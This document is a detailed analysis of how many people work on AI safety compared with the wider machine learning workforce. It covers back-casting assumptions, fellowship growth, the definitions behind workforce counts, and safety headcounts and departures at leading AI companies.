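In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from nothing. An organisation founded in year F that had N researchers in 2022 would then have had, in an earlier year t,

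N × (t − F) / (2022 − F)

In that post, DeepMind had 20 researchers and a founding date of 2012, so its estimated headcount grew by two a year and was 8 in 2016. In 2025 McAleese used a simpler rule, counting each organisation at its current size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, listed with 30 researchers and a founding date of 2010, is therefore counted as having 30 in 2016 and also in 2010, when it was a new start-up.

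A commenter asked why the number of technical researchers in 2016 was under 50 in the old post but over 100 in the new one. McAleese suggested two reasons, the longer list and the new rule. Applying each rule to each list in the published tables can separate their effects.

| Technical researchers in 2016 | 2022 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth since founding | 25 | 26 |
| Present size in every year | 110 | 108 |

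The longer list barely changes the 2016 estimate, but the new rule more than quadruples it. The newer graph's figure of a hundred technical safety researchers in the mid-2010s is therefore mostly the result of an assumption. For example, McAleese's table gives 2016 as the founding date for both OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so the 2025 back-cast counts them at full size in that year.

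The steady-growth rule errs in the opposite direction, because it gives an organisation no staff in its first year. McAleese later described the old model as starting each organisation with one person, which would raise the 2016 figure only to about 31. McAleese also noted that steady growth would be wrong for organisations that expand quickly and then level off. The real number for 2016 was probably between the two back-casts, but nearer the lower one. For 2015, the old list and rule give about 22, the new list and rule give 56, and the commenter who was there remembered at most 30.

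The rule also affects the growth rate, because a higher starting count means slower growth to the same total. Growth from 108 in 2016 to 604 in 2025 is 21% a year, which matches the rate McAleese reports from fitting a curve to the new data. Growth from 26 to 604 over the same period is about 42% a year.

Only 2022 has both a count made at the time and an estimate worked back from later data. McAleese counted 277 technical researchers that year, while the 2025 list gives 386 if every organisation is counted at its 2025 size. Growth from 2022 to 2025 was therefore 30% a year using the first figure, or 16% using the second. McAleese's count is the better one, although it includes 80 independent researchers, trainees and others whom the 2025 list mostly leaves out.

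The commenter who asked about 2016 also argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been working on safety for years, the past figures will keep rising, and the present figure must also be missing people. Judging by past revisions, the commenter suggested that the true number for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher than the count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

The 2016 revision came from the rule, so it doesn't support this, but the 2022 revision partly does. About 140 of the 386 FTEs come from some 20 groups and individuals that were already active in 2022 but had no row of their own in that year's table. These include research groups at Stanford and Peking University and an office in Berkeley that houses several safety projects. Some of these people may have been counted under "Other", and some of the groups were smaller in 2022 than they are now. Given this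 evidence, an undercount of up to 50% in 2022 is plausible. The same may be true of 2025, given what commenters wrote about universities, but 100% seems too high.

Back-casts can also undercount researchers in earlier years. Encultured AI had two researchers in the 2022 list but does not appear in the 2025 list, so the newer count for 2022 omits them. The 2025 list records only three closures, all in 2024. Neither list would include any groups that opened and closed before McAleese began counting.

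### 2026

The newest estimates are higher, but no published lists support them. The 2026 version of 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites McAleese's total of 1,100 and calls it a likely undercount, because it covers only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours instead estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, and compares this with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy.

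80,000 Hours gives a similar estimate in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, but adds that not all of these people focus on power-seeking AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours announced the article in October 2025 in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, so the figure may describe late 2025 as much as 2026. The article also gives a 2022 total of 300, which was 80,000 Hours' estimate before Hilton revised it.

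Todd gave a similar estimate when a reader asked how many people worked on each kind of AI risk. For misalignment, Todd was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on knowing the organisations in the field. The reply is undated and may be from 2025. Todd added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, but had not published them.

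Growth alone would not bring the total to a few thousand by 2026. If technical staff grew by another 21% after the 2025 count and non-technical staff by 30%, the rates in McAleese's analysis, there would be about 1,400 people. To reach 3,000, an estimate would have to include people working on other risks, or many people whom McAleese's method misses, such as academics, part-time researchers and staff at broader organisations. 80,000 Hours includes both groups, and its list of major risks extends to the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. "A few thousand" is a believable figure for that larger group, but placing it after 604 or 1,104 on a graph would wrongly suggest that the field had doubled or tripled in a year.

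Company staff might also add to the count, but Olson (2026) was struck by how few there were and wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

The number of people in training is the best sign that the field is growing quickly. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to finish research fellowships in 2026, in which newcomers usually spend a few months on a supervised project. Another 15 to 20 programmes prepare people for policy and governance, and together they probably have several hundred graduates a year. Many of the research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

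MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, has grown from 15 participants to 175, according to *BlueDot Stories*, a podcast from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. He also wrote that the number of researchers working in the field was growing by 25% a year, much more slowly than applications. Another version of the post gives the annual growth in applications as 80% for fellows and 120% for mentors, with the same 25% for researchers. Kidd does not explain where the 25% comes from. It is close to McAleese's 21%, but Kidd had shared data on organisations with McAleese, so the two figures may not be independent.

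These numbers are hard to reconcile with a field of 1,100 people. Growth of 25% a year would add about 150 people to the 604 technical researchers, less than a tenth of the 2,000 who will finish a research fellowship. Yet MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 have gone on to work on AI safety. If 80% of those 2,000 did the same, 1,600 people would join the field in a single year, more than McAleese's entire 2025 count.

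MATS is more prestigious than most fellowships, so the 80% figure probably doesn't hold for all of them. Some people also complete two or three fellowships, and some graduates replace researchers who leave. But many graduates may work at universities, companies and small new groups that McAleese's lists don't cover. Kidd mentioned about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, compared with the 116 active ones in McAleese's 2025 totals. There is too little published data on where graduates go to show how much each explanation contributes. Surveying graduates of all the larger fellowships would probably improve the headcount more than checking staff pages again.

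The fellows add less capacity than the same number of year-round researchers would. If 2,000 to 2,500 people each worked full-time for three months, they would contribute 500 to 625 FTEs over the year, and none of them would count under Hilton's rules. It is also unclear how many meet a definition based on existential risk. In the comments on Kidd's post, a critic of MATS claimed that half of its participants could not really say why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought this was wrong, but expected that participants now spend far more time on machine learning experiments, relative to reading about AI safety strategy, than they did three years earlier.

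As of April 2026, there was no reliable full count for that year of AI safety researchers, advocates and support staff across companies, universities, governments and non-profits. The table lists estimates by the year they describe. The estimates for 2022 and 2025 have the most evidence behind them.

| Year | Estimate | Stated range | Who is included | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | At most 30 | None | Existential-risk researchers | A participant's memory in 2025 |
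| 2015 | 56 | None | Technical FTEs | Back-cast from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, present size in every year |
| 2016 | About 25 | None | Technical researchers | Back-cast from McAleese's 2022 list, steady growth |
| 2016 | 108 | None | Technical FTEs | Back-cast from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, present size in every year |
| 2017 | About 30 | None | AI safety researchers | Todd, looking back in 2022 |
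| 2018 | 37, plus MIRI staff and 38 part-timers | None | People working on AI safety | Tally from September 2018 |
| 2020 | About 50 | None | Full-time technical researchers | Vox, cited by McAleese |
| 2021 | Under 100 | None | Full-time technical researchers | Presentation, cited by McAleese |
| 2021 | 450 | None | Highly engaged effective altruists working on AI safety | Cited by McAleese |
| 2022 | About 100 | None | AI safety researchers | Todd's thread, ten groups of ten |
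| 2022 | About 150 | None | Full-time technical researchers | Forum post, cited by McAleese |
| 2022 | 100 to 200 | None | Full-time technical researchers | Forum post, cited by McAleese |
| 2022 | About 300 | None | Technical researchers | Todd's later comment |
| 2022 | 300 | 100–1,500 | Everyone working on existential risk from AI | 80,000 Hours, from AI Watch data |
| 2022 | 277 | 99–558 | Technical researchers | McAleese's organisational count |
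| 2022 | 86 | 41–203 | Non-technical researchers | McAleese's organisational count |
| Start of 2023 | About 400 | 200–1,000 | FTEs working directly on existential risk from AI | Hilton's mean of three estimates |
| 2025 | 604 | None | Technical FTEs | Organisational count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| 2025 | 500 | None | Non-technical FTEs | Organisational count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
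| 2025 or 2026 | Thousands | None | People working on misalignment | Todd's knowledge of the organisations |
| 2026 | A few thousand | None | People focused on the main risks from advanced AI | 80,000 Hours' judgement |

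## Who counts as part of the machine learning workforce, and how many there are

Estimates of the machine learning workforce range from about 6,000 people worldwide to nearly 28 million in the United States alone. Some of the difference reflects growth, since the lowest figure dates from 2018 and the highest from 2026, but most of it comes from different definitions of the workforce. Companies and research groups have counted people who publish AI papers, people with doctorates, people who describe themselves as AI specialists, and people whose jobs involve building AI systems. One person can belong to all four groups, so adding the counts would not give a total.

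### Published researchers

Element AI, a Montreal company that sold AI software, counted 22,400 people who wrote papers for 21 leading AI conferences in 2018, according to VentureBeat's *Element AI CEO* (2019). One paper was enough to be counted, and the subjects included robotics, computer vision and natural language processing.

The count was 19% higher than in 2017 and 36% higher than in 2015, which implies roughly 18,800 authors in 2017 and 16,500 in 2015. According to Element AI (2019), its previous report covered only three conferences. Going from three conferences to 21 would almost certainly have raised the count by more than 19%, so the growth figures probably use all 21 conferences for every year.

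An author can be a student who helped with one experiment or the head of a large laboratory. BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* reported that only about 4,000 of the 22,400 authors, or 18%, were doing research with a notable impact on the AI industry. Using those 4,000 as the denominator would make the safety share more than five times as high.

Author counts mainly err by missing people who build AI without publishing. Element AI acknowledged that it might have left out private labs, think tanks and independent researchers, according to TechHQ's *There’s a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity*. The gap is probably widest at the companies that build the most advanced systems. Industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025 but about 11% of AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

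Conferences accounted for only about 24% of AI publications in computer science in 2024. For the next edition of its talent report, Element AI (2020) switched from conference papers to papers on the online archive arXiv, because it thought the limited places at conferences hid some of the field's growth. The change brought in more papers on applied methods, so the new group was broader as well as more complete.

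Stanford HAI also publishes a much larger count of AI "authors and inventors" from Zeki, a company that tracks AI talent. Zeki has identified 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to research, data repositories or new models, about 29 times the number of authors in Element AI's count. A third of the people Zeki identified, 220,520, are in the United States, followed by India with 50,460, Germany with 48,520 and the United Kingdom with 34,370. The published data cover 21 countries, which total about 523,000 people, some 135,000 fewer than Zeki's full count.

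Element AI counted authors from a single year, whereas Zeki's dataset goes back to 2010. Stanford HAI explains that Zeki carries a person's country and sector forward to 2025 when their career history has no end date for the latest job. Someone who left AI research in 2019 and never updated their profile could therefore still be in the total.

Leaving out China, by contrast, is a large omission that makes the count too low. China produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024, more than twice the US share of 7.3%, although the authors' country was unknown for 39% of publications. The 658,000 figure therefore overcounts active researchers in the countries it covers but undercounts them worldwide.

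### People with doctorates

Counting only people with PhDs limits the workforce to those with formal research training. In early 2018 Element AI searched LinkedIn for AI researchers with PhDs and found about 22,000 worldwide, a figure it later gave as 22,064. The year before, it had estimated that fewer than 10,000 people had the expertise to create machine learning systems. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) noted that this earlier estimate was widely cited although it was unclear how Element AI had arrived at it.

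In 2018, Element AI also ran a stricter search for people who listed specific programming tools such as Torch and Caffe, to exclude those who used "AI" as a buzzword. It found 6,138 experts, MobileSyrup reported. The company also put the talent pool at no more than about 90,000, according to Xconomy's *Diffbot's A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*. These two figures and the company's estimate of 22,064 all describe much the same workforce in the same year.

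Counting only people with PhDs would leave out most of those who contribute to AI research. Stanford HAI gives the proportion of authors and inventors with a PhD in each of the 21 countries, from 18% in Brazil to 51% in the United Kingdom. Multiplying each country's proportion by its total gives about 194,000 people with PhDs, or 37% of the 523,000. Limiting the denominator to them would also require a different safety count, since McAleese's includes engineers and analysts whatever their qualifications.

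Better records exist for the number of new doctorates each year. The Computing Research Association surveys university departments in the United States and Canada that award PhDs in computer science, computer engineering or information. Its *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that the departments that responded awarded 2,198 doctorates in the academic year 2024–25, with the largest share in specialties related to AI and machine learning.

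Inside Higher Ed reported that the share was 28% in an earlier edition of the survey, while SPE's *AI Index 2019 Assesses Global AI Research, Investment, and Impact* gave 21% for computer science graduates in 2018. If the share is still 28%, about 615 of the 2,198 are new AI doctorates.

Our World in Data's *Share of computer science PhDs specializing in artificial intelligence* reports that 61% to 74% of departments have responded to the survey since 2010. If the rate is still in that range and the departments that don't respond resemble those that do, the true number is between about 830 and 1,000. A wider definition would raise it further, because the survey counts robotics and computer vision in a separate category and doesn't cover statistics or physics departments.

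NCSES, a US government statistics agency, has a much lower figure. Its most recent table lists 295 doctorates in artificial intelligence, up from 167 three years earlier, out of 2,595 in computing. But it lists another 1,772 simply as computer science, and many of those graduates probably wrote theses on machine learning. NCSES doesn't classify theses by topic, which makes the two sources harder to reconcile.

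About 93,000 of the US authors and inventors in Zeki's data have PhDs. Even at 1,000 new AI doctorates a year, producing that many would take more than 90 years, so most of these people must have studied another subject or earned their doctorates abroad. Estimating the workforce by adding up past AI doctorates would therefore miss most of the researchers with PhDs, as well as everyone without one.

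### Self-described specialists

Other counts rely on what people write about themselves online. Element AI searched for people who identified themselves as AI specialists and estimated that there were 36,524 qualified specialists worldwide in early 2019. It reported growth of 66% from 22,064 the year before. If the earlier search required a doctorate and the later one did not, some of that growth came from the change in definition.

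Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had already published a far higher estimate in December 2017 of 200,000 to 300,000 AI researchers and industry practitioners, according to IndustryWeek. This range could be compatible with Element AI's 22,000 if "practitioner" is defined broadly enough that there were about ten other people working in the AI industry for every researcher with a PhD.

In 2018 Diffbot, a company that extracts data from the web, found 720,325 people with machine learning expertise, according to Xconomy. That was more than twice the top of Tencent's range, though it should have been smaller because machine learning is only one part of AI. Diffbot presumably counted people on weaker evidence of expertise, such as a mention of machine learning among their skills.

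Self-description can lead to both overcounting and undercounting. Someone who has taken a short online course can list machine learning as a skill, while a well-known researcher may have no profile. *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI website, confirms that members report their own skills, which LinkedIn then sorts into standard groups. LinkedIn doesn't test whether members have the skills they list.

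Coverage also varies by country. The OECD normally includes only countries where at least 40% of the labour force is on LinkedIn. It makes an exception for India, but warns that the results may be less complete. China, for example, ranked second in the world for authors of highly cited AI research, but was not among the five countries where Element AI found the most self-identified specialists. Practitioners in China were probably harder to find through the sources that Element AI searched.

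The companies also had commercial reasons to prefer certain results. Element AI sold AI products to businesses that might struggle to hire their own experts, so a talent shortage supported its sales pitch. Diffbot could use its larger number to advertise the reach of its web-searching software. These incentives don't make either figure wrong, but both companies' methods left them a lot of discretion.

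### Developers

Job-based counts avoid some of these problems because they start from what employers want people to do. The most detailed recent one comes from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026. It defines AI development jobs as those that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to building AI systems, including both models and applications that use AI.

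They reached the figure in six steps:

1. They selected 56,000 US job advertisements from a database run by the company Lightcast. Some came from a random sample of all advertisements, and the rest from a random sample of those that mentioned AI or machine learning.
2. Experts read 1,023 of the advertisements and judged 230 of them to be for AI development. A job qualified if it clearly contributed to building AI. If the contribution was uncertain, it qualified only if the job definitely required technical AI skills.
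3. The researchers wrote more than 60 rules for labelling advertisements automatically. The phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counted in favour, for example, and the job title "attorney" counted against. Some rules used language models to judge the main duties. Software then combined the results into a provisional label for each of 50,000 advertisements.
4. They used these labels to train a classifier, a statistical model that sorts advertisements into AI development and everything else, and tested it on 108 advertisements that people had labelled by hand.
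5. They ran the classifier on all 484.6 million US advertisements in the database from January 2010 to February 2026. It identified 1.6 million AI development jobs, or about 0.3%.
6. For each occupation, they multiplied the share of advertisements that were for AI development by the number of people employed in that occupation, then added up the results.

The last step can be written as

AI developers = sum over occupations of (AI share of advertisements × people employed)

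Over the whole period, 52% of job advertisements for data scientists and 94% of those for machine learning engineers were for AI development. If an occupation had 100,000 workers and a share of 52%, it would add 52,000 to the total. The other data scientists might work on sales forecasts or dashboards.

The sixth step is the main source of error. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita assume that the AI share of job advertisements in an occupation matches the AI share of its current workers, and acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI jobs. Advertisements show whom employers want to hire next, while the workforce includes people they hired years ago. In an occupation that is moving towards AI, recent advertisements would give too high an estimate of the current share, and an average going back to 2010 could give too low an estimate.

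The classifier may also add more errors than its test results suggest. Its scores imply that it recognised 43 of the 45 AI development jobs in the test and wrongly accepted 7 of the 63 others. It must do far better on advertisements for nurses or truck drivers than on the difficult cases in the test, because at the test's error rate of one in nine it would have found more than 50 million AI jobs instead of 1.6 million. But AI jobs are so rare that even one mistake per thousand advertisements would add about 485,000 false matches, or 30% of the 1.6 million. A test with 63 non-AI advertisements is too small to detect an error rate that low.

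The definition matters more than either problem for a comparison with safety researchers. The 519,000 include people who connect existing models to business software, and managers such as vice presidents of engineering make up a large part of the estimate. Project managers can count if they contribute directly to technical work. Most of the people counted don't do research. Many technical safety researchers would also qualify because they train and test models, but a theorist who works only with mathematical proofs probably would not.

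CSET's older method, from 2021, gives a total of nearly 28 million for the same country and month, about 54 times as many. That would be about one in six employed Americans. The older method counted everyone in any occupation on its AI list. The new definition includes about half of data scientists but at most 1.9% of the 28 million, so most of the difference must come from large occupations in which very few people build AI.

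CSET now argues that older methods mix three labour markets: people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in other jobs, and people whose tasks AI may change. A government planning training courses might care about all three. Only the first is relevant to the safety share, so the 28 million figure is unsuitable as a count of people who make AI more capable.

### Conference attendance

Conference attendance figures are easy to find and appear every year, but they are only a rough substitute for a headcount. The major conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had a combined attendance of 101,120 in 2025. NeurIPS was the largest with 26,380, followed by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) with 11,040. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had 8,000.

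That last figure weakens an argument Aschenbrenner made in 2023. He cited ICML's 2021 attendance of 30,000 to support the rough figure of 100,000 researchers, but the conference was online that year, and Stanford HAI attributes the spike to the virtual format. Attendance in 2021 was almost four times that of 2025, even though AI research had grown a great deal in between.

Online conferences include researchers who can't get a visa or pay for a flight, but they also make it easy for people with only a passing interest to register. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) warns that virtual attendance is harder to measure exactly. The 30,000 figure is therefore weak evidence for the number of researchers, and it can't be compared directly with attendance in a year when people had to travel.

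Aschenbrenner did not calculate the 100,000 figure from the ICML figure, so correcting the ICML figure does not show that 100,000 was too high. Zeki's later count of 658,000 authors and inventors suggests that 100,000 is, if anything, too low for everyone who contributes to AI research. It may still be far too high for the narrower group who advance the state of the art, but attendance at a general conference doesn't measure the size of that group.

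The combined 2025 figure of 101,120 is close to Aschenbrenner's 100,000, but it counts attendances, so someone who goes to three conferences is counted three times. If the average attendee went to two, it would represent about 50,000 people. The figure also misses researchers who attend no major conference in a given year, who may be the majority, and some of them may be shut out because popular venues can fill up. There is no reason to expect the overcount and undercount to cancel.

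Comparisons between years also need care. The totals combine in-person and online attendance, according to Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026), and conferences have changed format several times since 2020. The 2026 edition also covers more conferences than the 2025 version, which covered thirteen. According to Stanford HAI, the figures come from the organisers, either through their websites or on request. They are therefore probably accurate as records of registration, but they do not measure the size of the workforce.

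### The same safety count with different denominators

McAleese's 2025 count of 604 technical safety FTEs is a very different share of the workforce depending on how the workforce is defined. The table uses only recent workforce figures, including Todd's estimate of the number of researchers working on frontier AI. The number of people with doctorates is calculated from the country totals above.

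| Comparison group | Area | Size | 604 as a percentage | About one per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI researchers, Todd's estimate | World | Under 10,000 | Over 6% | 17 or fewer |
| NeurIPS attendance, 2025, Stanford HAI | World | 26,380 | 2.3% | 44 |
| Attendance at major AI conferences, 2025, Stanford HAI | World | 101,120 | 0.60% | 167 |
| AI authors and inventors with doctorates, 2025 | 21 countries | 194,000 | 0.31% | 320 |
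| AI authors and inventors, 2025, Stanford HAI | United States | 220,520 | 0.27% | 365 |
| AI developers, March 2026, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita | United States | 519,000 | 0.12% | 860 |
| AI authors and inventors, 2025, Stanford HAI | World except China | 658,000 | 0.09% | 1,090 |
| CSET's older, occupation-only definition, March 2026 | United States | Nearly 28 million | 0.002% | 46,000 |

The highest percentage in the table is about 2,800 times the lowest, even though every row uses the same count of safety researchers. Uncertainty about that count has a smaller effect. If McAleese missed half of the technical researchers and the true number is about 1,200, every percentage doubles, a smaller change than switching between counting US developers and counting US authors and inventors.

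Several rows also compare a world count with a US one. The 604 safety researchers include people in other countries, such as the 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, but the 519,000 developers are all in the United States. The resulting 0.12% is too high for both the United States and the world, because some of the safety researchers work outside the United States and most countries' developers aren't counted. If half of the 604 worked in the United States, the US figure would be about 0.06%.

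A rough world estimate can assume that developers are spread across countries in the same way as Zeki's authors and inventors. The United States has about a third of those authors and inventors outside China, so its 519,000 developers would imply about 1.55 million developers outside China. The 604 would be about 0.04% of that total, and adding China's developers would lower the share further. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption, since a country can have many software developers and few published researchers.

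Most of these percentages are also ratios rather than true shares. Zeki's dataset covers people at companies and academic institutions, so it may leave out safety researchers at non-profits and government institutes. The conference totals exclude safety researchers who didn't attend. The 604 figure is in full-time equivalents, while every denominator is a count of people or attendances.

Among the large groups, Zeki's authors and inventors are the closest match for people who contribute to AI research, even with China missing. CSET's 519,000 is better for comparisons with everyone who builds AI products. Neither suits the comparison people most often want to make, between safety researchers and the people training the most capable models. Most of the people training those models work at a handful of companies and publish little, so they make up a small fraction of every large count in the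 table, and the counts miss some of them.

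## Safety staff at the leading AI companies

Some people think the most useful comparison is within the few companies that build the most capable models. A safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic can study a model before its release and may be able to change how the company trains it, while a university researcher usually has to wait for the public version. The developer's own staff are best placed to notice first if a new model is dangerous, so the number of safety researchers at these companies may matter more than the worldwide total.

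Safety researchers at these companies have also influenced ordinary products. Goldman (2024) noted in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the most effective ways to stop chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons came from people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The comparison is also cleaner than most, because a company's safety staff are among its employees and the result is a true share. But it leaves out most of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 604 technical researchers, of whom 70 work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Outside groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute also test the companies' models. If Anthropic hired ten people from METR, its safety share would rise without the field growing.

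### Olson's count

The best-known estimate comes from Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column of March 2026. Olson called it "a rough estimate" and wrote that spending on safety roles looked like "a rounding error" compared with the money spent on making the systems more powerful.

The numbers usually quoted from the column come from secondary accounts. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on a news curation website, reports that Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so the share was about 3.4%. According to Mentat, the counting method is undisclosed and the column does not define a safety role. The 3.4% therefore rests on a columnist's rough count, reported by a minor source, and shouldn't be quoted as an established figure.

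The missing definition could change the result a great deal. Mentat points out that alignment research, red-teaming, policy, and trust and safety are different jobs. Trust and safety staff deal with abuse of a product, for example by finding and banning accounts that use a chatbot for fraud. Hilton counts only direct work on existential risk, so few of them would qualify, but a columnist could reasonably include them all.

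The split by company suggests that Olson's definition was broad. Mentat gives roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That is more than twice the 70 that McAleese gave for those two companies in 2025. Both companies hired in the meantime, and commenters thought McAleese's figures were too low, but a broader definition probably explains much of the difference.

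OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post about Olson's column. By the same split, about 4.4% of them worked on safety, compared with at most 2.7% at the other three companies combined. This is surprising because Anthropic has the stronger reputation for safety. OpenAI may really have had the larger share, since the other three include xAI's tiny team and Google DeepMind's many scientists. But the figures would look the same if Olson's sources used "safety" more loosely for OpenAI than for the others.

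### Team sizes and departures

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. Those who had left included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the heads of the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike left.

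The figure of 16 is better read as a minimum for August 2024, because Kokotajlo described only what happened to the original 30 people and didn't mention anyone hired to replace them. People often read the numbers instead as a fall in the group's size from 30 to 16. The figures also leave out people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products, and Goldman wrote that there were certainly others doing that work.

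Mentat's figure of 200 for OpenAI in March 2026 is more than six times Kokotajlo's 30, but the difference doesn't show that the safety staff grew sixfold. Kokotajlo counted people concerned with future systems that might escape human control, while Olson's count seems to include at least some people who work on current systems.

OpenAI reorganised again in February 2026, when it disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months. Intelligibberish describes the team's job as ensuring that the company's work benefits humanity. OpenAI moved the team's seven members to other parts of the company, and its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist". Given its remit, the team may have done little technical research, so its closure is better evidence of how OpenAI organised this work than of how many safety researchers it employed.

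There are no comparable before-and-after figures for the other companies. The main source for Anthropic and Google DeepMind is still McAleese's count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. After a reader asked why it included Google DeepMind but not the safety and governance teams at other frontier companies, McAleese agreed to add more of those teams.

| Date | Company | Who is counted | People | Source |
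|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2024 departures | OpenAI | AGI safety staff | About 30 | Kokotajlo, in Goldman |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Those of the 30 who remained | About 16 | Kokotajlo, in Goldman |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Technical safety FTEs | 40 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Technical safety FTEs | 30 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Mission Alignment team | 7 | Intelligibberish |
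| March 2026 | OpenAI | Safety staff, undefined | About 200 | Mentat |
| March 2026 | xAI | Safety team | 2 or 3 | Mentat |
| March 2026 | All four companies | Full-time safety staff, undefined | About 373 | Olson's count, in Mentat |

The narrower figures give a lower share. Kokotajlo's original 30 at OpenAI, McAleese's 40 and 30, and three people at xAI add up to 103, or less than 1% of 11,000 employees. The total mixes figures from three years and is almost certainly too low for 2026. Even so, it suggests that Olson's 3.4% could fall by a factor of two or three if the count covered only technical research on severe risks.

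Most news from the rest of 2026 is about departures. In February, safety researchers resigned from both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). One was the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. In July, OpenAI said that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). In October, Fortune wrote of "safety firings" at the company.

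These reports cannot show whether the teams shrank, because newspapers cover a well-known researcher's resignation but not the arrival of several junior ones. Some departures also leave the four companies' combined total unchanged. Chang noted that several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic, and any safety researchers among them would still be counted. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, over the danger of human extinction, drew the most attention. It may not belong in a safety count, however, because Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe Coxon only as an AI researcher.

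A headcount can still understate the effect of departures, because experienced researchers take knowledge of the company's models with them and new hires may have less standing to object to a release. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were becoming marginalised at OpenAI, and described a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish research about its risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Neither was neutral, since Kokotajlo had resigned over such concerns and the company was defending its reputation.

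### Total headcounts and hiring

The companies' total headcounts have grown quickly. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025, an average increase of nearly 80% a year. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* found that the number of employees at some frontier companies was at least doubling every year. In March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If it did so with the same 200 safety staff, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. It would have to hire about 155 more safety staff to keep the share constant.

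Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). This is one of the most reliable headcounts available because it comes from the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. The blog Intelligibberish had put the number at about 1,500 in March. Both figures could be right only if Anthropic more than tripled its staff in six months, so the earlier one was probably already out of date when it was published.

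Epoch AI, which tracks the companies' finances and staff, warns that headcounts appear only sporadically and that a newly reported one may be months old. Because staff numbers are doubling every year, a six-month-old headcount is about 30% too low, which makes the safety share look about 40% too high unless the safety count is equally old. Olson's 3.4% is certainly out of date, since by September Anthropic alone had nearly half as many employees as all four companies together had in March.

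The headcounts also cover different jobs at each company. According to Epoch AI's *AI companies*, the figure for Google normally includes only its main AI division, Google DeepMind. OpenAI's figure includes lawyers, recruiters and other support staff. Many of the people who do these jobs for Google work outside Google DeepMind, as does the existing sales organisation that sells its Gemini models. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had identical research departments, Google DeepMind would therefore appear to have the higher safety share.

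Outsourcing also affects headcounts. In March 2026, xAI had 27 openings for people to produce or label training data, work that other companies mostly give to contractors. Anyone xAI hires permanently for these jobs adds to its headcount, but a contractor doing the same work for a competitor normally does not add to the competitor's.

Job advertisements give some idea of which departments are growing. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analysed the roles that leading companies were advertising in early March 2026. The largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI was "go-to-market", which covers sales and related work.

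| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of go-to-market) | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | Not given | 12% | Not given | 7% |

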